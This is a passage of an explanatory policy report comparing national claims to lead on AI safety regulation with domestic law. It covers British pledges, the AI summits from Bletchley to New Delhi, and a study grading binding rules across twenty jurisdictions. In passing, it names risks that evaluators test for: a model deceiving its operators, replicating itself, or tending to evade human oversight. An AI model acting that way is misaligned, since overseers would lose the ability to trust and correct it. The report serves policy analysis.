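# Gaps between national ambitions to lead on AI safety regulation and domestic AI policy

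## What governments mean when they claim to lead on AI safety regulation

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In December 2026 Britain still had no AI statute and no timetable for one, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, had just told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before a national bill. The closest Britain has come to legislating is a clause that ministers tabled in October 2026 for a cyber security bill, which Parliament has not yet passed. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies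 and test their products.

Other governments have made similar statements with similarly little law behind them. A claim to lead is a government's statement that it is, or intends to be, at the front of international work on AI safety rules. Such a claim can be judged against the government's domestic instruments, which are the laws, regulations, guidance, codes, strategies and public bodies through which it acts on AI at home. The gap is the difference between what the government says it will lead on and the rules it has adopted and applied at home. Judging how wide a country's gap is and why it exists requires establishing what the government promised, whom its domestic rules bind and with what legal force, whether anyone applies them, and what has kept the government from doing more.

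### The basic terms

General-purpose AI means models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies build products on. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, can for example draft a letter, write computer code or answer customers on a shop's website. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not general-purpose because it does only one job.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition governments agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. Because "today's" models keep changing, anyone drafting a rule for frontier AI has to choose a threshold and then keep updating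 it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt. In July 2023 the White House collected safety pledges from seven AI companies, covering models more powerful than any then on the market, a threshold set by models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. When eight more companies signed in September, their pledges instead covered models more powerful than each company's own best. A company well behind the leaders had therefore pledged to test its next model even if that model was nowhere near the frontier.

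Binding law, or hard law, consists of rules that a public authority can enforce with legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act is the standard example, and Wang and colleagues also count President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as hard law. Soft law consists of guidance, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty. In May 2024, for instance, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*.

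Soft law lets companies try different ways of meeting a commitment, and one code can serve countries with different legal systems. It can even outlast hard law: the Trump administration repealed the Biden order in January 2025, while the companies' pledges to the White House stayed in place. How far the companies honoured them is less clear. Wang and colleagues checked the public documents of 16 signatories against 30 indicators taken from the pledges. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy), 11 of the 16 scored zero. These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct, since the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and may have had good reason to keep security arrangements private. But the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the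 pledges, so outsiders had no way beyond public disclosures to tell whether the companies had kept them.

A developer duty is an obligation on the company that builds a model, rather than on those who use or sell it. A country can have many laws that apply to AI without imposing any developer duties. A British bank that screens loan applicants with AI already has responsibilities under data protection, equality and consumer law, but no AI statute requires the company that trained the underlying model to test it for dangerous capabilities. The Bletchley signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but this is a statement of principle that no court or regulator can enforce.

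A requirement to report serious incidents is perhaps the simplest developer duty to check for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares these requirements across jurisdictions that matter in AI, excluding the United States and China. Eight of the twenty have none for general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The EU comes closest to a complete chain of reporting duties, but each provider there reports only on its own model, and nobody has to combine the reports and look for patterns across companies.

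An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain announced the first in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers on a voluntary basis. Its evaluators were to examine, among other things, whether a model makes it easier to acquire weapons, and whether it can deceive its operators or replicate itself without their help. Ministers said the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. If its staff find a dangerous ability, they can warn the company and the government, but they cannot stop the launch. By October 2024 seven jurisdictions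 had a comparable body, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024): the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

### Convening, testing and writing rules

Politicians who say their country leads on AI safety seldom specify what they mean by "leads." They may mean that it convenes other states at summits, setting the agenda and drafting the text they sign. They may mean that it has scientific and testing capacity, usually through a safety institute. Or they may mean that it writes binding rules, which foreign companies must follow to sell in the country and which other legislatures may copy.

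Sunak's speech moved between these senses. "Leading on AI", he said, "also means leading on AI safety", and the government's strategy was "to lead at home; to lead overseas". At home, he offered £100 million for an expert taskforce, which he said was more than any other government was spending on AI safety, and a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of early or priority access to their models. Overseas, he offered a summit. The sentence about the home of regulation comes in the passage on the summit, and he did not propose a law anywhere in the speech. His concrete offers were all testing and hosting, though someone in the audience could fairly have taken "regulation" to mean rules.

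These activities draw on different resources, which largely explains why a country can do well at one and badly at another. Convening takes a venue, some diplomatic standing and a text loose enough for everybody to sign. Testing takes money, scarce specialists and companies willing to hand over their models. In mid-2024, *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, from the finance and economics policy forum OMFIF, put initial funding at £100 million for the British institute, C$50 million for the Canadian one and $10 million for the American one. Binding rules cost the state less money, but they take a parliamentary majority, an enforcement body and agreement on what exactly to require. Britain has struggled to reach that agreement. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that presents itself as a global leader on AI regulation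 but cannot agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address, questions that a declaration can leave open but a statute has to settle.

Strength in one activity does not automatically bring strength in another. Canada has a body that evaluates AI, and the United Arab Emirates has a financial supervisor. Either body could receive reports of serious incidents, but neither country requires anyone to submit them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes this as a separation between capacity and authority.

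The British ministers who founded the institute reasoned that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively, so testing should come first and inform later rules. This was a reasonable position in 2023. In 2024, when most countries were still gathering information, OMFIF thought the key test for the institutes would be the deliberation of mandatory rules. It also cited the governance researcher Robert Trager, who has compared voluntary commitments to letting car manufacturers regulate themselves. The argument for testing first becomes harder to sustain with each year that testing continues and no rules follow.

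### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Convening other countries is the form of leadership with the clearest public record, because governments have held four AI summits and published what they agreed. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration is mostly about frontier AI. Its signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop "risk-based policies" in their own countries, while recognising that national approaches might differ.

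South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts agreed there. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to build a network for AI safety science and a declaration that, among other things, supported the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, signed a longer statement in which they recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This comes closer to a promise of rules at home than anything in the Bletchley text, although a framework might be no more than guidance. The ministers also described what would make a model a severe risk, such as an ability to help non-state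 groups obtain biological weapons or a tendency to evade human oversight. They planned to identify thresholds for such risks, aiming to have proposals ready before the next summit.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its host had renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Macron called the moment "a time for innovation and acceleration", and the American vice president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) quotes both remarks and traces the turn to governments' growing wish to win a national race in AI. The United States did not sign the closing Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and Planet, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute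 the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was open to the public, and about 300,000 people came. The declaration had 88 endorsers when it appeared, including the US and China, according to Fortune (2026), and 91 by the following month. The nonbinding text is about access, skills, energy and economic growth. The version that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and most of the initiatives that the signatories took note of are also labelled "voluntary".

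The number of signatures more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the commitments on frontier AI disappeared. The lighter text probably helped to bring Washington in. An American official at the summit repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign of possible openness to cooperation if it is voluntary. It also gives a more sympathetic reason for the change of subject, which is that much of the world wants a share of AI and fears being excluded from it more than it fears the models themselves. Safety work continued on the margins. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, presented its new edition in New Delhi, and the American institute still convenes an international network of its counterparts.

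The way the summit series is run also makes such swings easy. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, point out that the series still relies on informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host sets. They propose a durable secretariat and a separate track for sustained work on frontier AI. Without such changes, a country that leads by hosting a summit leads for only one meeting, and the next host can change the topic.

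The next AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. In February 2026 the Swiss president said the meeting would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules, as BOOM reported in *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By August the official priorities were prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Britain has moved its own effort to the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. It hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety there, as Burnham announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 AI summit. Both it and Switzerland are on the list of eight jurisdictions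 that do not require anyone to report a serious incident caused by general-purpose AI.

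## Turning a claim to lead into a promise that can be checked

Sunak's "geographical home" and Burnham's Manchester Compact are both claims to lead, but neither phrase shows whether the government promised to do anything at home. The first step in assessing a gap is to check the exact wording for a promise.

*The fulfillment of parties election pledges* (Thomson et al., 2016), a political science study of 12 countries, counted a statement as a pledge only if it was detailed enough for researchers to test afterwards whether the party had fulfilled it. The study could leave out vaguer statements, but an assessment of claims to lead has to include them because some of the best-known claims are vague. A simple method is to fill in six fields for each statement: who said it, to whom, what act the speaker promised, whom it would bind, by when, and in what legal form. If the speaker left something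 out, that field stays blank.

### The six fields

The speaker's name helps readers judge whether that person could deliver what was promised. A prime minister can commit a government, an opposition party can promise only what it will do if it wins, and a backbench MP cannot commit anyone. The name also identifies which government made the statement.

The meaning of a pledge depends partly on its audience. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation that tracks Labour's promises, asks what a "reasonable, fair-minded voter" would have understood by a pledge (*Government Tracker FAQs*). An investor or a foreign minister might have understood it differently. Audiences also differ in whether they can, or want to, challenge a broken promise. MPs can summon a minister who made them a promise, while technology executives who were promised regulation may be content if none arrives.

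For the act, the most useful distinction comes from University of Toronto researchers who have checked G7 countries' summit promises every year since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) separates instruments, the actions leaders decide to take, from outcomes, the goals. An outcome counts only if it can be measured. The researchers accept "growth", which gross domestic product measures, but usually reject "peace" or "prosperity" alone. Safe AI is closer to peace because governments have no agreed measure of it, so a promise about AI safety needs an instrument, such as a bill, before anyone can check it.

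Governments can most easily blur the part of a promise that specifies whom it would bind. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised rules for AI companies and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The ban would bind the people who make the images, so a government could pass it and point to a new AI law without having imposed any duty on AI developers.

A promise without a date is hard to check. In July 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would "shortly launch a consultation" on its AI proposals. Fourteen months later Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) that no consultation had appeared. She was right to complain, but Kyle had set no deadline, so nobody could say exactly when he had broken his promise.

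Legal form needs its own field because British politicians use "regulation" loosely. Sunak's government used the word for an approach that left most AI problems to existing regulators and created no new statute. "Framework", "principles" and "standards" are even vaguer. If a government promised only guidance and published it, there is no gap, however little the guidance achieves.

### Three British texts

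Three British texts seem similar but differ greatly in the six fields. Sunak told London Tech Week in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be both the "intellectual home" and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. A year later, in the manifesto chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour promised to ensure that AI was safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King read its programme to Parliament on 17 July 2024. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), states that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models.

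| Field | Sunak, June 2023 | Labour manifesto, June 2024 | King's Speech, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said it | The prime minister | A party in opposition | The King, for the new government |
| To whom | The technology industry | Voters | Both Houses of Parliament |
| Act promised | None | Introduce binding regulation | Try to establish legislation |
| Whom it would bind | Nobody named | The few companies building the most powerful models | "Those working to develop" such models |
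| By when | No date | No date; by implication, the next Parliament | No date; by implication, the coming session |
| Legal form | "Regulation", undefined | Binding regulation | Legislation |

Sunak's "geographical home" sentence expresses a wish. *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction* (2019) describes how researchers graded the sentences of 22 Australian party manifestos by how specific they were. A promise of $1 million for a named community precinct scored 7, while a promise to build a stronger economy, which they classed as a general pledge, scored 3. Sunak's phrase belongs near the bottom of that scale. It could mean hosting a meeting or passing a law, so no evidence could settle whether he succeeded. In the sentence just before it, he made a much better promise, with a specific act and a deadline. He said that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety "later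 this year", and it did so at Bletchley that November.

Labour's pledge is the strongest of the three because it specifies an action and who it applies to. But the party did not say what the companies would have to do, how powerful a model must be for the rules to apply, or when the rules would arrive. Kyle later supplied some of this detail, saying ministers would legislate to require frontier labs to release their safety data. Labour did not claim in the pledge to lead the world, but the pledge is a domestic promise with which the international claims can be compared.

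The AI commitment in the King's Speech applies to roughly the same group as the manifesto's, but its verb is weaker. In the sentence before it, the government "will legislate" on workers' rights, and the official text names the Employment Rights Bill in brackets. On AI, the government will only "seek to establish" legislation, and no bill is named. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found it odd that AI was also missing from the bills listed in the government's background notes. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the wording "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto's, which understates the change. The speech is firmer in one respect, since "legislation" is a clearer legal form than the manifesto's "binding regulation".

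The Toronto researchers list "seek" among the verbs that create a commitment, alongside "pledge" and "promise", so coding the line as no promise would be too harsh. But it is only a promise to try. Ministers who drafted a bill, failed to agree on it and gave up could truthfully say they had sought to legislate.

There is some evidence that wording of this kind affects delivery. The Toronto researchers coded more than 200 G20 commitments by their verbs and found that a verb's strength predicted compliance better than any other factor they tried. For the 2025 G7 summit, they report average compliance of 78% with strongly worded commitments and 35% with weakly worded ones, but they had halved the weak ones' scores as a penalty for low ambition. Their overall average of 75% implies that the weak ones scored about 70% before the halving. Soft wording is therefore a reason to check delivery more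 closely, but little more than that.

### Ways to get the promise wrong

The most common mistake is probably to treat an economic ambition as a safety promise. A government that wants its country to be an "AI superpower" is talking about companies, investment and computing capacity. At London Tech Week, Sunak said his goal was to make Britain the best country in the world for technology businesses, and cited a count of 134 unicorns (private companies worth over a billion dollars) as support. Labour's manifesto promised support for the AI sector and fewer planning barriers to data centres a few lines before the pledge on binding regulation. New data centres would help fulfil the first promise but not the pledge on regulation. If the speaker would consider a claim fulfilled once the industry had grown, the claim is an economic ambition.

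LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports another example, from President Trump's speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. He said the United States "leads the world in super intelligence" and would continue to do so "safely and responsibly". On safety, he added only that his government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice. He proposed no rules for developers and rejected any global scheme of control. A few hours later, Burnham claimed a lead on the rules themselves and proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. His proposal names an action, but one that depends on other governments and leads to soft law. British officials had also threatened AI companies with legislation if they were not open about new models. That threat belongs in the notes, since the government can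 drop it without breaking its word.

Another mistake is to hold a new government to its predecessor's words. Starmer's Labour government, which replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, never promised to make Britain the home of AI regulation. The official website labels old speeches with the government that published them, which helps avoid this mistake. When Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, however, both had led Labour governments elected on one manifesto. Full Fact says its *Government Tracker* checks "Labour's pledges, not Sir Keir Starmer's", and the tracker reports that Burnham said he was "going to work to the 2024 manifesto". The promise of binding regulation therefore passed to him unless he disowned it. The tracker doesn't show whether he has kept it, because the pledge is not among the 95 it follows.

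Even people who identify the right government can misremember what it promised. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes members of the House of Lords who were frustrated in 2026 that Starmer's government had not produced the "comprehensive AI legislation" it had promised. Neither of the 2024 texts promised comprehensive legislation. Labour had promised rules for only a handful of companies.

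Headlines often inflate such claims. Euronews (2024) noted that before the King's Speech, observers had widely predicted a bill like the EU's AI Act, and several outlets then reported the speech as though it had announced one. Robson's *King's Speech* (2024) ran under a headline that had the UK about to "establish formalised AI regulation framework", although its text acknowledged that there was no official announcement of a bill. Tech Monitor applied the King's words to "the bill". Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) had a fair headline, and its first sentence added that ministers had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". UKTN (2024), a technology news site, gave the most careful same-day reading, reporting that the line was not an explicit commitment to introduce a bill. Writers can avoid this inflation by finding the original text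 and copying its verb.

Headlines can also exaggerate a retreat. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session of Parliament (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The headline in Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) said the bill had been "scrapped", though the article called it only "very unlikely". Kendall had spoken about one session and one kind of bill, which left open a narrow law for the few companies named in the manifesto.

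Her statement still has to go on the record, because the remaining mistake is to quote an aim without noting that its author later changed it. Labour's aim changed several times. In 2025 Kyle delayed a narrow bill to prepare a wider one covering safety and copyright, according to Tech Monitor. After Kendall's remarks, the government said in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". That shifts the focus of regulation from the companies that build models to the organisations that use them, with an exception left open for a few systems.

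Full Fact rates an abandoned or altered pledge as "not kept" and tracks the new version separately, while accepting that a government may have had good reasons to change course. This rule is sensible because a government could otherwise avoid ever being rated as failing by replacing any promise it was about to miss. It is hard to decide when a promise has changed, because ministers seldom announce that they are dropping one. The evidence on Labour's pledge conflicts, since Kendall moved away from a general bill in 2025 and Burnham endorsed the whole manifesto in 2026. Both statements should be recorded with their dates.

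### The country record

Six fields per statement are too many for comparing countries, so the country record reduces the whole assessment to the same five lines for each country.

| Line | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Promise | The speaker's words and the date, with any act, addressee, deadline and legal form; any later change or withdrawal |
| Legal force of the home rules | Binding law, soft law or nothing; for a law, whether it is in force yet |
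| Whom the rules bind | Developers of the models, or only those who use or sell them |
| Whether anyone applies them | The responsible authority and what it has done |
| Reason for any shortfall | The government's own explanation, with other people's explanations marked as theirs |

For Britain in December 2026, the promise line would have two entries. The first is Labour's manifesto pledge of binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models, which has no deadline and which Burnham adopted with the rest of the manifesto. The second is Burnham's aim of agreeing international principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They need separate entries because achieving one would not achieve the other.

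The promise line should be filled in before anyone looks at the rules. Otherwise, someone who already knows that Britain hosted a summit and passed no AI statute can find a success by choosing Sunak's sentence as the promise, or a failure by choosing the manifesto. If a government has never claimed to lead on AI safety rules, the entry is "none". Its rules may be weak, and that may be a serious problem, but it has no gap for the record to measure.

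## Recording and grading the rules a country has at home

After the country's promise, the country record covers how much legal force its own rules have and whom they bind. Titles are a poor guide to either. South Korea's AI Framework Act and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI are both called frameworks, but the first is a statute and the second is soft law. Someone has to read the texts, decide which ones count, and grade what each requires.

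*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which Josephine Schwab and four colleagues published in August 2026, is probably the most detailed attempt to record and grade domestic AI rules. It covers four areas, including the reporting of serious incidents, on which eight jurisdictions have no rule, according to the paper. Five researchers spent more than seven weeks searching and coding, and few readers could repeat that. But the same steps work for a single country, and each one prevents a particular mistake.

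### Finding the rules that count

Schwab's team chose jurisdictions that are influential in AI but host no frontier developer. They used the threshold from a 2025 California law, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. By outside estimates, the largest models from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold. The sample includes the EU as a separate jurisdiction, alongside its members France and Germany.

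The researchers began with the policy lists of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. They then searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They did not accept news reports or summaries as evidence of what a rule required. They used the same search terms everywhere, whether or not they expected to find anything. They ended a search only after an outside expert on the jurisdiction had read the results and identified no other texts.

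Many texts about AI do not specifically concern general-purpose models, so the team screened every candidate. A text passed if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI. A text with no definition could still pass if its rules responded to risks specific to these models. Two risks always qualified: loss of control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

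The text also had to direct an identifiable actor to do something, which excluded catalogues of good practice. The team exempted national strategies from this requirement and accepted bills that had not yet passed. The results may therefore include strategies that contain only intentions and bills that never become law.

The screening excluded the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, because it covers AI systems in general and mentions neither of the two qualifying risks. The convention opened for signature in 2024, and eight jurisdictions in the sample had negotiated or signed it, but none received credit for doing so. This is the right result for judging a gap between ambition and domestic policy, since a government can sign a treaty on AI without placing any duty on the companies that build the models.

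The inclusion criteria were met by 101 instruments. Twelve of them qualified only on the loosest basis, which was defining generative AI without mentioning the wider range of tasks that makes a model general-purpose. Removing those twelve as a check left the main findings in place and made them slightly stronger.

### Coding each provision

The team graded documents section by section because a single statute can contain a strict duty in one section and a vague aspiration in the next. They copied the exact words of each relevant section into a separate record, then sorted the records into four areas, ranging from the assessment of a model's risks to the aftermath of an accident.

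| Area | What a provision has to do | What does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Direct someone to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause very serious harm | Assessing the effect of one decision on one person |
| Evaluation and verification | Direct someone to test a model or system, or to check a claim about it | Ordering an audit without specifying what the auditor examines |
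| Prohibitions and monitoring | Ban a use, a capability or a harmful result, or direct someone to watch for breaches | Setting up an authority without giving it any such task |
| Serious incident reporting | Direct someone to report serious harm after it has happened | Reporting near misses |

For each provision, the researchers recorded who had to act. This field matters most for judging a claim to lead on frontier AI because it separates developers' duties from other duties. In evaluation, for example, 43 provisions apply to organisations that deploy AI and 40 to providers, the companies that supply it.

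The dataset has two grades for legal force. One records whether the document is binding law, soft law, strategy, or non-binding text such as a bill. The other records the wording of the provision, such as "must", "should" or "shall not". Keeping the grades separate stops readers from mistaking firm language for law. Most of the dataset's 94 requirements phrased as "must" are in documents that no court would enforce.

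A recommendation worded as "should" can still be enforceable in practice. In 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI to financial institutions. The guidance is soft law, but an expert reviewer told the researchers that a bank ignoring it would risk its licence. They therefore marked a "should" as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers. Only 55 of the 181 recommendations met that condition.

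Some cases are hard to grade even with these rules. In 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, passed a resolution on how judges and court staff may use AI. The team counted it as binding law in the paper's findings but labeled it soft law in the list of sources. The resolution contains ten of the 18 Brazilian provisions that the team counted as binding. A person grading one country should write down the reason for each grade so that others can disagree with it.

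### Recording what is missing

The team also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas. If they could not finish the search, or doubted it, they marked the coverage as uncertain. Of the 587 records in the dataset, 382 describe provisions and 205 are confirmed absences.

Most lists of AI policies contain only what exists, so a blank can mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. South Africa might not appear on such a list. Here, its entry shows that researchers searched all four areas and found no rules, and that an expert checked the result. The only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026.

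Even a confirmed absence is weaker evidence than a provision, which anyone can look up. The researchers describe a confirmed absence as the documented result of a specified search and accept that a better-resourced search might overturn it. A country record should therefore list the provision as "none found", with the date and the places searched.

### Wide coverage, little binding law

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments largely agree on which subjects to address, but they differ much more on legal force. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. About half the sample has no binding provision of its own. This group includes Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa, as well as France and Germany, whose binding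 rules come from the EU.

Definitions follow a similar pattern. Only 42 of the 101 instruments define general-purpose AI or something equivalent, and only five of the twenty binding ones do. Governments have tended to be precise in guidance and strategies, where the wording matters little. A missing definition matters more in a statute because it can leave unclear whether the duty falls on the company that trained a model or on a business that built a product with it. It also gives a company more room to argue that its model falls outside the rule.

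Evaluation has the widest gap between total and binding provisions. The team found 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, but only six are binding. According to the detailed findings, two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. But according to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which contradicts the finding on South Korea. The EU duty is certain, but anyone completing South Korea's record should read Article 30 first. On either account, none of the other eighteen jurisdictions has such a duty of its own.

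Even where governments ask for testing, they usually let companies or agencies test themselves. Of the 136 provisions, ninety allow self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. Most of the provisions do not define a pass. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results.

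The results in the other areas are similar. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority, and the rest let the organisation that wrote the analysis keep it internal. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI and 24 ban a capability. An official can check a model for a banned capability before its release but can act against a banned use only after somebody has attempted it. Outright bans are also the least likely to include a way to detect breaches, and 27 of the 39 specify none.

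### How Japan and Kenya cover everything without binding law

Japan and Kenya have provisions in all four areas, but none of them is binding. The team counted an area as covered if any text that passed the screening addressed it, whatever its legal force.

Japan has five instruments, four of them soft law and one a strategy. The most demanding is a 2026 guideline on how government bodies buy and use generative AI. Its provisions are worded like orders, but they create no legally enforceable duty, and the only companies they cover are those that want to sell to the state. Under the guideline, suppliers have to complete check sheets and meet testing requirements, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. Public bodies have to report AI incidents to another part of the government.

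A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If that is true, Japan's soft rules may change companies' behaviour more than their grade implies. The researchers could not have learned this from the texts alone, and their interviews covered only Japan, Canada and Chile. Japan's record should still grade the rules as soft law and include the expert's account on the line about whether anyone applies them.

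Most of Kenya's coverage is still planned. It has a national strategy, a code of practice and a bill before a Senate committee that would place mandatory duties on AI providers. On incident reporting, it has only a promise in the 2025 strategy to create a reporting channel, which does not yet exist. If the bill passes, Kenya will have some of the strictest rules in the sample. For now, its record should show soft law in force and a bill pending.

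Coverage can also be very thin. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area, if France and Germany are credited with EU law, but only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in each. A country said to "cover" AI safety from testing to incident reporting may therefore have only one paragraph of guidance on each subject.

### Counting laws

A much quicker method is to count a country's AI laws. The best-known count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It covers national laws related to AI that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, France and Japan with 10 each, Italy with 9 and the United Kingdom with 6, while China passed 1.

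Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the figures and explains how the count works. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and the compilers then combine AI-based analysis of the texts with manual checks. They include only enacted laws and count each one once, however many AI provisions it contains. Both publishers warn that the number of laws does not measure their importance. Stanford HAI also changed its method this year, so comparing a country's new total with one from an earlier edition could show a false rise or fall.

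Setting the count beside the provisions shows how far it can mislead. The table covers seven countries that appear in both datasets.

| Country | AI-related laws passed, 2016–25 (Stanford HAI) | Binding provisions on general-purpose AI, July 2026 (Schwab's team) | Binding duty on model developers to assess risks or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 17 | 8 | Yes |
| France | 10 | 0 of its own | Only through EU law |
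| Japan | 10 | 0 | No |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 12 | No |
| Germany | 5 | 0 of its own | Only through EU law |
| Brazil | 3 | 18 | No |
| India | 1 | 1 | No |

Japan has passed ten AI laws, more than three times as many as Brazil, but none of its provisions in the sample are binding. Brazil has 18 binding provisions, the second-largest set in the sample. One of Japan's laws, its 2025 act on AI research and use, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan. It is an AI law, but it mainly organises the government. Brazil's provisions come from three instruments on criminal, judicial and electoral matters. At least two of these are resolutions of judicial bodies, which a search of legislative websites could easily miss.

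Brazil's lead does little to address concerns about frontier models either. The judicial resolution binds courts that use AI, and the electoral one binds people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither requires developers to test anything. Counting binding provisions is better than counting laws, but only the last column of the table can be used to judge a claim to lead on frontier AI.

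Some laws in a count may even work against regulation. American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, by Stanford's separate tally. A simple total gives equal weight to two state laws from that year: California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and Montana's Right to Compute Act, which protects people's use of computing resources from undue government restriction.

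The count of one law for China is also misleading because it leaves out rules already in force. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists three sets of these, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The count probably omits them because government agencies issued them rather than the legislature.

### Inventories and checklists

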